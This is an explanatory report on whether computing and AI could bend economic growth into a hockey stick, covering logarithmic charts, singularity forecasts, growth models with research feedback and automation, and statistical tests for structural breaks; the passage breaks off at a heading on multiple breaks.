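# Hockey-Stick Growth in Technology: The Evidence from Computing and Productivity

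## What counts as a hockey stick

A hockey-stick trajectory is a long period of slow growth followed by a sharp, sustained rise in the growth rate. The name comes from the shape of an ice hockey stick laid flat, with a long straight shaft and a blade that turns up. Economists mostly apply the term to living standards. In CORE Econ's *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits*, part of an economics textbook, the classic chart plots GDP per person (the market value of a country's yearly output divided by its population) from 1000 to 2018 for Britain, Japan, Italy, China and India. All five stay below $3,000 until the 1800s. By 2018, Britain and Japan are near $38,000 and India is near $7,000. The bend is sharper for Japan, where growth rose abruptly at about 1870, than for Britain, where it began around 1650 and built up slowly.

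Since the mid-twentieth century, some writers on technology have expected computers to cause another bend in the growth curve. A chart is a poor way to check such a claim, because several ordinary kinds of growth produce a similar curve.

### Ordinary and logarithmic scales

Much of the confusion comes from the scale of the vertical axis. On an ordinary (linear) scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so each gridline might add $5,000. On a logarithmic scale (which economists also call a ratio scale), equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the gridlines might be $500, $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000. Exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate, appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a faster rate makes the line steeper.

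A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years grows at a constant rate of about 7.2 percent a year. The table shows its height on two ordinary linear charts, one ending at year 60 and the other at year 100. The last column shows its height on a logarithmic scale, measured in doublings.

| Year | Value | Share of chart height (chart stops at year 60) | Share of chart height (chart stops at year 100) | Doublings so far |
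|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 6% | 0.4% | 2 |
| 40 | 16 | 25% | 1.6% | 4 |
| 60 | 64 | 100% | 6% | 6 |
| 80 | 256 | – | 25% | 8 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 100% | 10 |

By year 40, the quantity is well into its climb on the first chart but still looks flat on the second. If the "knee" is the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height, it always sits 3.3 doublings, here 33 years, before the right-hand edge. That puts it at year 27 on the first chart, year 67 on the second, and year 167 on a plot extended to year 200. The last column rises by two every time.

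The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did much to popularise the knee. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined it as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, marked it on a linear plot, and wrote that information technology was just beginning to reach it. By the arithmetic above, an author in 1985 or 2025 could have drawn the same plot with the knee close to the present.

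The idea can still be reasonably defended, because an exponential can become important at a definite date if it grows large relative to something fixed. Kurzweil's example is a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 percent of the water, and seven doublings later, a factor of 128, they cover all of it. The size of the lake doesn't depend on how anyone draws the chart, so the date when the pads cover it is real, even though they grew at the same rate throughout. An earlier essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), gives a better example from technology. During the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and everyone noticed. The number of nodes doubled twice in each period, so the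 growth rate was the same even though the effect on the public was far greater in the second.

China's growth rate did rise over time. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* reports that Chinese GDP per person grew from $1,057 in 1960 to $9,658 in 2010, a compound average of 4.52 percent a year. At that rate, the rule of 70 (divide 70 by the percentage growth rate to get the approximate doubling time) gives about 15 and a half years per doubling, but the first doubling took 22 years and the second about 13. The bend is clear on a logarithmic scale too, and it follows the start of economic reform in the late 1970s.

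### Jumps, spurts and S-curves

A logarithmic scale disposes of the steady exponential. Three other paths can still pass for a hockey stick.

Suppose output per hour grows 2 percent a year, and then a new tool makes everyone 10 percent more productive within one year. Growth then returns to 2 percent. People stay richer permanently, but the growth rate has not changed. On a logarithmic scale, the result is a step between two parallel lines. An analyst who looks only at the five-year average containing the step will find growth of 4 percent and may conclude that growth has doubled.

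If the same gain takes five years, growth really is 4 percent in each of them, then falls back to 2, and the economy ends up exactly where the one-year jump would have left it. While such a spurt lasts, its data are identical to those of a permanent break. No statistical method can distinguish the two during that time, so an observer has to wait or have an independent reason to think the cause will persist.

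An S-curve starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off at a ceiling. In the logistic curve, the standard version, the growth rate equals a starting rate multiplied by the share of the ceiling still unused. With a starting rate of 10 percent a year, growth is 9.9 percent when the quantity stands at 1 percent of its ceiling, 5 percent at the halfway mark and 1 percent at nine-tenths. The lower half looks like a take-off on an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale the curve never bends upward, because its growth rate falls from the start, but the early decline is too small to see in noisy data. A new technology on an S-curve can also temporarily speed up the growth of a larger total, such as national output. The overall growth rate rises as the technology becomes a bigger part of the total, then falls again as the technology nears its ceiling.

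People disagree about how much this should worry a forecaster. In *All exponentials are eventually S-curves*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant objects that anyone who fits an exponential without saying when it ends has built an inadequate model. Another replies that it is enough to put an upper limit on the time axis and predict nothing past it. The reply seems right for describing data, but it is not much help to someone who wants to know what happens next.

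Kurzweil answered that S-curves come in chains. Each method of computing gives exponential growth until it runs out of potential, and then a new method takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Together, these curves can form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, or something steeper. From 49 calculating machines built over the twentieth century, Kurzweil estimated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. These doubling times correspond to annual growth of about 26, 41 and 100 percent. Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is superexponential, and it curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. The claim that computing has grown this way is much stronger than the claim about the knee and, unlike that claim, could turn out to be false.

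### A working definition

In this report, a series counts as a hockey stick if its growth rate rises by a stated multiple over a short part of the record and then stays up. A structural break, in statistics, is a date when the slope of a trend changes, so a hockey stick is a series with a large, lasting upward break.

The definition uses a multiple because the same increase in percentage points matters much more in some series than in others. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) gave rough doubling times for the past few centuries of 70 years for population, 35 for consumption per person and 15 for scientific progress, and two years for computing power over the preceding half-century. These correspond to annual growth rates of about 1, 2, 5 and 41 percent. Two extra percentage points would double the growth rate of consumption but would be hard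 to detect in computing. When the old rate is close to zero, a multiple is not informative and both rates have to be given instead. A multiple also requires a quantity measured in meaningful units, such as dollars or calculations per second. Scores on AI tests generally don't have such units.

Whether a turn is "short against the record" depends on how long the record is. Hanson estimates that consumption per person grew by 0.0 percent a year in 1750 (a very crude figure), 0.8 in 1825, 1.3 in 1905 and 2.0 in 1995. That is a sudden turn in a record of ten thousand years, but a gradual acceleration with no obvious date for the break in a record that begins in 1750. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, finds that growth rates over the whole of history range across five orders of magnitude. That range rules out a steady exponential,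 but by itself it doesn't show whether growth turned sharply once or accelerated continuously over a long period.

Development economics has a precedent for requiring faster growth to last. In *Growth Accelerations*, Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004) found more than 80 rapid accelerations in national records since the 1950s that lasted at least eight years. Reut Group's *Growth Accelerations* (2007) sets out the thresholds: growth per person must rise by at least two percentage points, stay higher for eight years, and be at least 3.5 percent at the end of the period, and output must exceed its earlier peak. The last condition excludes countries that are merely recovering from a slump.

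The results of any such filter depend on its thresholds. SUERF's *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* points out that this one finds no acceleration in India since the early 1990s, because growth there never rose by two full percentage points for eight years. Yet CORE Econ's logarithmic chart shows India's line getting steeper after the reforms of 1991. The break was real but too moderate to pass the filter. The eight-year condition also means that a break that began in 2026 could not pass before 2034.

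Anyone claiming a break therefore has to say how large it is, and arguments about AI often conflate two very different sizes. A modest break is a rise in productivity growth of about one percentage point. If output per hour grows at 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent, it will be 10 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and 34 percent higher after thirty. That would be a major event in economic history, but it would look unremarkable in any single year. Explosive growth is economic growth many times faster than today's, commonly put at 20 or 30 percent a year or more. At 30 percent, an economy doubles in a little over two and a half years and reaches nearly fourteen times its original size in ten.

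These differ greatly in how quickly anyone could detect them. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), fits a simple textbook model to quarterly US growth from late 2020 to 2025 and projects it through 2027 with a 99 percent prediction band. A single quarter at an annualised 10 percent would fall well outside the band, but one at 5.1 percent would fall inside it and so would not be evidence of a break. About twenty quarters of post-pandemic data are a weak basis for a model, and a rebound from a war or a financial crisis could also produce a 10 percent quarter. Even so, explosive growth would show up quickly, while a modest break might take most of a decade to confirm.

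### Productivity and price-performance

Labour productivity, one of three measures that recur in this debate, is real output per hour worked. If a workshop makes 1,000 chairs in 500 hours one year and 1,071 chairs in 510 hours the next, its output grows 7.1 percent, but its labour productivity grows 5 percent, from 2.0 chairs per hour to 2.1.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Economists get it by subtraction, weighting each input by its share of national income:

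TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × growth in hours)

Suppose capital's share is one third and labour's is two thirds. If output grows 3 percent, capital 3 percent and hours 1.5 percent, then TFP growth is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 percent, and labour productivity growth is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 percent. If an investment boom then doubles capital growth to 6 percent, with hours and TFP growth as before, output grows 4 percent and labour productivity 2.5 percent. Labour productivity growth rises by a full point, enough for a modest break, while TFP growth stays at 1 percent. A country that builds many data centres could see this pattern without getting any better at turning inputs into output.

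Price-performance is computing speed per unit of money, adjusted for inflation. Suppose a $2,000 computer performs 1 billion operations a second, and five years later a $2,200 computer performs 8 billion. If prices in general rose 10 percent in between, the second computer also costs $2,000 in first-year dollars, so price-performance has risen eightfold, or about 52 percent a year. Productivity never grows nearly that fast, and a rise in price-performance need not carry over to productivity. Hanson's explanation was that other inputs, such as trained people, do not get cheaper at the same pace, which limits the overall gain.

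### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Writers on this subject usually trace the idea to an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam reported this in one sentence of a long memoir, in his own words, with no data and no date. Kurzweil later quoted it as von Neumann's own statement and took it to mean that progress is exponential.

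That reading fits badly because the relevant kind of mathematical singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, and an exponential is finite at every date. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic, and its percentage rate has to keep rising. Kurzweil granted in 2001 that growth rates stay finite, and described the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, which is the same idea as the knee.

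Ulam's sentence gave no cause, but in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed one. An "ultraintelligent machine" would surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that is stronger evidence against his timing than against the mechanism. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity and wrote that von Neumann seemed to have had only normal progress in mind.

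The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He estimated the computing power of a brain and extrapolated that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s. No series has to bend for this argument to work, because a steady exponential eventually crosses a fixed line, as with the lily pads. His premise about hardware was controversial from the start. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a short memoir of these forecasts, Moravec (2004) recalls concluding in the early 1970s that the laboratory's mainframe was far too weak even for simple vision. John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, hardware costs would be of little use in predicting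 when AI will match the brain.

Kurzweil went furthest, extending the acceleration from computers to the economy. His 2001 essay predicted US growth above 3.5 percent a year, and FAI compared that prediction with actual growth from 2002 through 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in two one-year spurts, in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. In a 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, but argued that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital products.

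## Growth models that produce a sudden acceleration, and what prevents one

A growth rate that keeps rising needs a cause. Most models that produce one rely on feedback: the better technology gets, the faster it improves. Let A be the level of technology, starting at 1, and let it follow the law

dA/dt = g·A^(1+e)

Here dA/dt is the amount added to A per year, g is the initial growth rate, and e is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of g·A^e. When e is zero, the growth rate stays at g and A grows exponentially. When e is positive, the growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

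To find the date, put everything involving A on one side and integrate from the start:

(1 − A^(−e)) / e = g·t, which rearranges to A^(−e) = 1 − e·g·t

As A grows without limit, A^(−e) shrinks to zero, and the right-hand side reaches zero at t = 1/(e·g). With g at 2 percent and e at 0.5, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. Before then, the growth rate is g/(1 − e·g·t), which in this example equals 200 percent divided by the number of years left.

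| Year | Growth rate | A with feedback | A at a steady 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 8% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 6.0 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 7.2 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 7.4 |

The growth rate takes 50 years to double the first time, 25 the second and 12.5 the third. An economist looking back from year 95 would see a hockey stick, but there was no structural break because g and e never changed. At year 50, the same economist would have seen growth rise only from 2 to 4 percent, with little reason to expect it to reach 20 percent within another 40 years.

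The blow-up date is very sensitive to e. Cutting e from 0.5 to 0.1 moves it from year 100 to year 500, so a small error in estimating a weak feedback shifts the forecast by centuries. No real economy becomes infinite, so the law must fail before the blow-up date, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

If e is negative, the same law produces slowing growth. With e at −0.5, the growth rate of A falls from 2 percent to 1 percent by year 100 and to half a percent by year 300, although A never stops rising.

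### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists approach the sign of e through the idea production function, which relates new discoveries to research effort and to existing knowledge. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^φ

R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort raises the pace of discovery, and it is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If R is constant, the equation reduces to the feedback law, with φ equal to 1 + e.

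In 1990 the economist Paul Romer built a model with φ equal to one, in which a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a steady percentage rate. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen several-fold without raising growth, which suggests that φ is below one. If so, growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. When that number grows at rate n, technology grows steadily at λn/(1 − φ). Growth explodes with a constant number of researchers only if φ is above one.

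Most evidence puts φ well below one. Jones and Tonetti's preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) sets λ at 1 and φ at −2, following a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues. With those values, each time technology doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep the same percentage growth. If the research force grows 3 percent a year, technology grows 1 percent a year.

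Feedback can still win if better technology increases research effort. In earlier centuries it did so by supporting more people, and AI might do so by performing the research. Suppose research effort rises in proportion to A^η. Then the pace of discovery is proportional to A^(φ + λη), and growth explodes when

λη / (1 − φ) > 1

With Jones and Tonetti's values, η has to exceed 3, so a 1 percent improvement in technology must lead to more than 3 percent more research. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out this condition. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that fully automating research is not enough to produce such an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

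### Nordhaus and the falling price of computing

An economy can also accelerate while the pace of invention stays constant, as it does in a model from Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). The model has two inputs, labour and information capital (such as computers and software), and the outcome depends on how easily information capital can replace labour. Nordhaus called this substitutability the key question for the singularity.

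The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative cost changes. If the elasticity is 1.25, a 1 percent fall in the cost of capital relative to labour leads firms to use 1.25 percent more capital relative to labour. Because quantity rises by more than price falls, capital takes a growing share of total spending. If the elasticity is below one, the rise in quantity is too small to offset the fall in price, and capital's share shrinks even as firms install more of it.

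Capital's share of income is the weight that capital gets in overall growth. If labour and the number of machines stay constant and each machine becomes 10 percent more productive every year, this adds 3.3 percentage points to growth when capital earns a third of income, and 6.7 points when it earns two thirds. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, capital's share keeps rising, so growth speeds up even though the rate of technical progress stays constant.

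Growth would level off at 10 percent if that were the only effect, but a richer economy also buys more machines. Once labour hardly matters, output is proportional to the stock of machines multiplied by their productivity. A constant saving rate then makes the stock grow faster each year, because each machine yields 10 percent more output to reinvest than the year before. The growth rate eventually rises by roughly 10 percent a year. This growth is superexponential, but output never becomes infinite in finite time.

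Nordhaus's simulation used an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour and capital that improves 10 percent a year. When growth accelerates also depends on the saving rate and the starting point. Suppose people save a quarter of income, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and the initial capital stock is worth three years of output and earns a third of income. Then growth starts at 4.4 percent, reaches 10 percent after about 30 years and 20 percent after about 50, and is above 50 percent by year 70, when capital earns over 90 percent of income. For the first few decades, this economy would look like one with a modest break in its growth trend.

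An elasticity below one reverses all of this. At 0.5, the ratio of capital income to labour income falls by about 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in effective capital. As computing gets cheaper and more plentiful, its share of the economy shrinks, and growth slows towards the rate at which the slower input improves. This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, whose standard example was live music. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but the players' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. As slow-improving sectors take up a growing share of total spending, their slow progress increasingly limits the growth of the whole economy.

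In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argued that the model does not fit the data. Nordhaus had tested six of its predictions, and four had the wrong sign. Hanson added that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below one, in which case the mechanism should run backwards. He still thought the model set a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple economic model of a singularity that fitted the data better.

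Most estimates of the elasticity fall below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of the literature that favours 0.3 and newer papers with values between 0.4 and 0.7. Evidence from computers also suggests a value below one. By Jones and Tonetti's account, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If the elasticity were above one, that share should have risen sharply.

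All these figures, though, come from a period in which machines could do only some jobs, so an elasticity estimated from accounting software and industrial robots might not hold for a machine that can do a whole job. A reader who replied to Hanson's post argued that the value of a calculation need not keep falling if computation makes it possible to get around physical limits on energy and materials.

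### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti deal with that problem by dividing production into tasks. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.3. A hospital can replace a typist with software, but more typing can't make up for a missing surgeon. Every task is therefore a potential weak link. Even if output were infinite at every task but one, total output would still be limited by that one.

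The model gives a neat answer to a hypothetical question: how much richer would the economy be if machines did some tasks infinitely well? If those tasks now account for a share s of spending and the elasticity between tasks is σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, and by about 2 percent if it is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of GDP. If that work became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by a little under 20 percent with σ at 0.3, 50 percent at 0.5, and 238 percent at 0.75. With σ at 1, the gain would be infinite. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly at the level of tasks.

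These one-off gains raise the economy to a new level. Long-run growth depends on the tasks that remain. Suppose people must always do 5 percent of tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Perfect automation of the other 95 percent makes output about 3.6 times as large when σ is 0.3, and then growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that this rate is half a percent a year. If machines eventually do everything, no slow input remains and growth explodes. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review what theory implies for the case in which AI does essentially all work and machines can produce more machines.

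Weak links also explain why past automation has been so valuable without causing explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had only gotten better at a fixed set of tasks, the improvements would soon have added little to output because the remaining human tasks would have held it back, so the gains came from automating more tasks. If firms had used machines only for the tasks they performed in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth from 1950 to 2023.

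That figure depends on shaky data about which tasks machines performed in each decade. The authors got the data by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half what Deep Research's answers implied, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### When machines do the research

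Research also consists of tasks, and automating them connects the substitution argument to the feedback law. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general treatment. In its model, progress in one research sector, such as software or chips, makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

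The exact test uses a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each sector. Each entry is the percentage by which one sector's progress speeds up when technology in that sector or another improves by 1 percent. Growth explodes if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds one. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the whole network of sectors amplifies a boost once its effects have spread through the network.

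Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6 percent and chip research by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent improvement in chips has the matching effects, 0.6 percent on chip research and 0.5 percent on software research. Growth in either sector alone would fade, because 0.6 is below one. But if both improve by 1 percent, each then advances 1.1 percent faster. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, which is above one, so growth in the two sectors together becomes explosive. A correct estimate of diminishing returns in software alone could therefore still lead to the wrong conclusion about AI as a whole.

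In a simple simulation matched to recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all of software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, which produces a singularity within six years. The simulation takes this automation as given, so it does not forecast when the six years would begin. Full automation of software research is also a strong assumption, because it removes every human weak link from that sector at once.

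Opinions on the separate loops vary even among people who think an explosion is plausible. The research organisation Forethought, drawing on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the same economists, put the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 percent. It gave about 65 percent for the loop through better chip designs and 80 percent for the loop through producing more chips. These figures are judgements, and they are highest for the loops that depend on factories, which are presumably the slowest to start.

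Jones and Tonetti also automate research in their model, so automation yields ideas and ideas yield more automation, but this feedback is slow. If AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector, growth per person rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. In a second version, where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income in this version becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require human labour.

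The two versions differ mainly in the automation rate, which is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti summarise the overall strength of the feedback in a number, Φ (phi), that again has to exceed one for an explosion:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

The 0.5 percent is the yearly improvement of people at their tasks, the 1.43 comes from the elasticity of 0.3, and the 3 percent is initial output growth. An automation rate of 1.7 percent, as in private business, gives a Φ of about 1, and a rate of 4 percent, as in computers, gives about 2. By this approximation, the threshold is an automation rate of about 1.75 percent, so the historical American economy is almost exactly at it, according to data that came from a chatbot. With Φ so near 1, crossing the threshold would make very little difference for decades, though a great difference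 eventually. In the private business version, the scenarios for complete and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

Jones and Tonetti disagree with Davidson and colleagues about how fast machines will take over the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti allow that automated research can produce an explosion. Davidson and colleagues allow that weak links exist, but found that their result still holds if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives a reason to expect delay. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Nearly all such links have to be removed before growth takes off. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to how seriously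 they take these bottlenecks.

AI is meant to do any task, so the historical automation rate seems a poor guide to what it could do, and the computer-industry version is perhaps the fairer test. But even in that version, growth takes more than thirty years to become explosive. Shortening that to six years requires the software research sector to have no weak links left.

### Is the research loop strong enough?

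A narrower question is whether AI progress can keep speeding up while all outside inputs, such as chips, money and people, stay fixed. In a July 2026 note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper they had written on this question with seven other economists. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", because some people use it for any feedback and others only for fully autonomous progress.

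This work belongs to the same family as Davidson and colleagues'. It builds on their framework, and Basil Halperin is an author of both papers. What it adds is an attempt to put numbers on the loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power required to train a model to a given level of ability. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds one:

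return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the λ/(1 − φ) of the idea production function. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. For the third factor, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. In past data, each 1 percent gain in efficiency has corresponded to a gain of about 0.065 ECI points, which makes the third factor 6.5 in the formula's units.

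For the product of the two quantities to exceed one, each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. The paper's estimate of the actual increase comes from a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. About 16 ECI points separate Claude Opus 4.8 from the models of early 2025, when the gain was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. The product, which measures the loop's strength, is therefore a little under 0.6. It is lower if the engineers overestimated their gains, which the paper describes as very likely.

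A loop with a strength of 0.6 would multiply the effect of each increase in chips or staff by 2.5, because an initial push of 1 returns as 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.22, and the whole series adds up to 2.5. Progress would look fast, but it would depend on those increases continuing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same boundary with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above one, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, and below one they die away. Crossing the boundary would be hard to detect from the data, because the paper concludes that a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible and that very rapid progress can occur without crossing it.

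The conclusion that the loop is still too weak is sensitive to its assumptions. Published estimates of algorithmic progress reach tenfold a year. If efficiency grew that fast while research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If that amounts to a large rise in total effort, the threshold is higher, because each unit of effort has been producing less progress than the calculation assumes. The authors also expect the 9 percent figure to rise, since better models help researchers more. In the July note, METR's two researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

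If research effort responds strongly enough, bottlenecks could still end the acceleration early. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a shortage of computing power for those experiments may limit progress. The evidence is inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The two versions of its model gave conflicting answers.

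Progress could also slow because AI improves some parts of training more than others. If training involves two steps that use equal resources, and AI can improve only one of them, then even an infinite improvement in that step only doubles overall efficiency. Some steps also have limited room to improve. Low-level code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Either limit would make the acceleration temporary rather than self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

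The same unevenness could let AI research accelerate sharply without speeding up economic growth. The research loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, but economic output depends on much broader abilities, which may advance slowly because there is little data about messy practical work. Discoveries in software and mathematics could then come rapidly while the economy still grew at 2 to 2.5 percent, as in Jones and Tonetti's slower version.

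## How to test a series for a break

The models in the last section can produce a bend without a structural break, or a break that hardly shows for decades, so a chart won't show whether a break occurred. Statistical tests check only whether two trends fit the record so much better than one that chance is a poor explanation. The tests are easiest to follow on yearly growth rates, where a hockey stick appears as a lasting rise in the average.

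### Testing one date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a date chosen in advance in 1960. The analyst takes the average growth rate over the whole record, squares each year's distance from it, and adds up the squares to get S₀. Doing the same with separate averages before and after the suspected date gives S₁. The test statistic is

F = ((S₀ − S₁) / k) / (S₁ / (n − m))

Here n is the number of years, k is the number of coefficients that may change at the date (one, the average), and m is the total number of coefficients in the split model (two). Two averages never fit worse than one, even on random numbers, so the test compares the improvement in fit with the scatter that remains.

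Suppose growth averages 1 percent over ten years and 2 percent over the next ten. In each decade, four years are a point above the average, four are a point below, and two are exactly on it. Then S₁ is 16, S₀ is 21, and F is 5 / (16/18), or 5.6. According to the table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, a series whose average never changed would exceed 3.79 only 5 percent of the time, so the analyst concludes that growth rose. (The table assumes a long record. With 20 years the threshold is about 4.4, which 5.6 still passes.)

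The break date has to come from outside the series, such as the year a product went on sale. An analyst who picks the year where the line on the chart turns up has in effect searched every date, so the critical value of 3.79 no longer applies.

### Searching for the date

Richard Quandt suggested computing F at every possible date and keeping the largest value, now called the sup-F statistic. The difficulty is that the largest of many values will often be high by luck. Donald Andrews worked out how high in 1993, and his 2003 table corrects and refines the figures. These are the values that a series with no break exceeds 5 percent of the time, when one coefficient may change:

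| Dates searched | Critical value |
|---|---|
| One fixed date in the middle | 3.79 |
| Middle 10 percent of the record | 5.65 |
| Middle 50 percent | 7.87 |
| Middle 70 percent | 8.68 |
| Middle 90 percent | 9.71 |

With the usual search over the middle 70 percent, the example's F of 5.6 is well below the critical value of 8.68. The same twenty numbers therefore count as a break only if the analyst chose the date beforehand.

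Bruce Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends not testing for a break in the first or last 15 percent of dates, because a trend can't be estimated reliably from a handful of observations. In an annual record from 1947 to 2025, this excludes roughly the last twelve years, which is awkward for claims about AI. Andrews has a separate test for the end of a record, which compares the most recent stretch with every earlier stretch of the same length. If few earlier stretches fit the old trend as badly as the latest one, the trend has probably changed.

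In short records, the standard table can also overstate the evidence for a break. Hansen applied the search to quarterly American GDP growth from 1960 to 2011, with seven coefficients free to change. According to the table, the probability of a statistic at least as large as his was 0.8 percent if there was no break. He then used a bootstrap, which repeats the test on simulated data with no break and the same explanatory variables. The probability rose to 10.6 percent, so the apparent break was no longer statistically significant.

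A significant break can still have a very uncertain date. In the same example, the best-fitting date was the end of 1980. One method gave a 90 percent confidence interval from 1979 to 1982, while a more cautious method gave one from 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best-fitting date. Anyone crediting a break to a particular invention should report the interval as well as the date.

### More than one break

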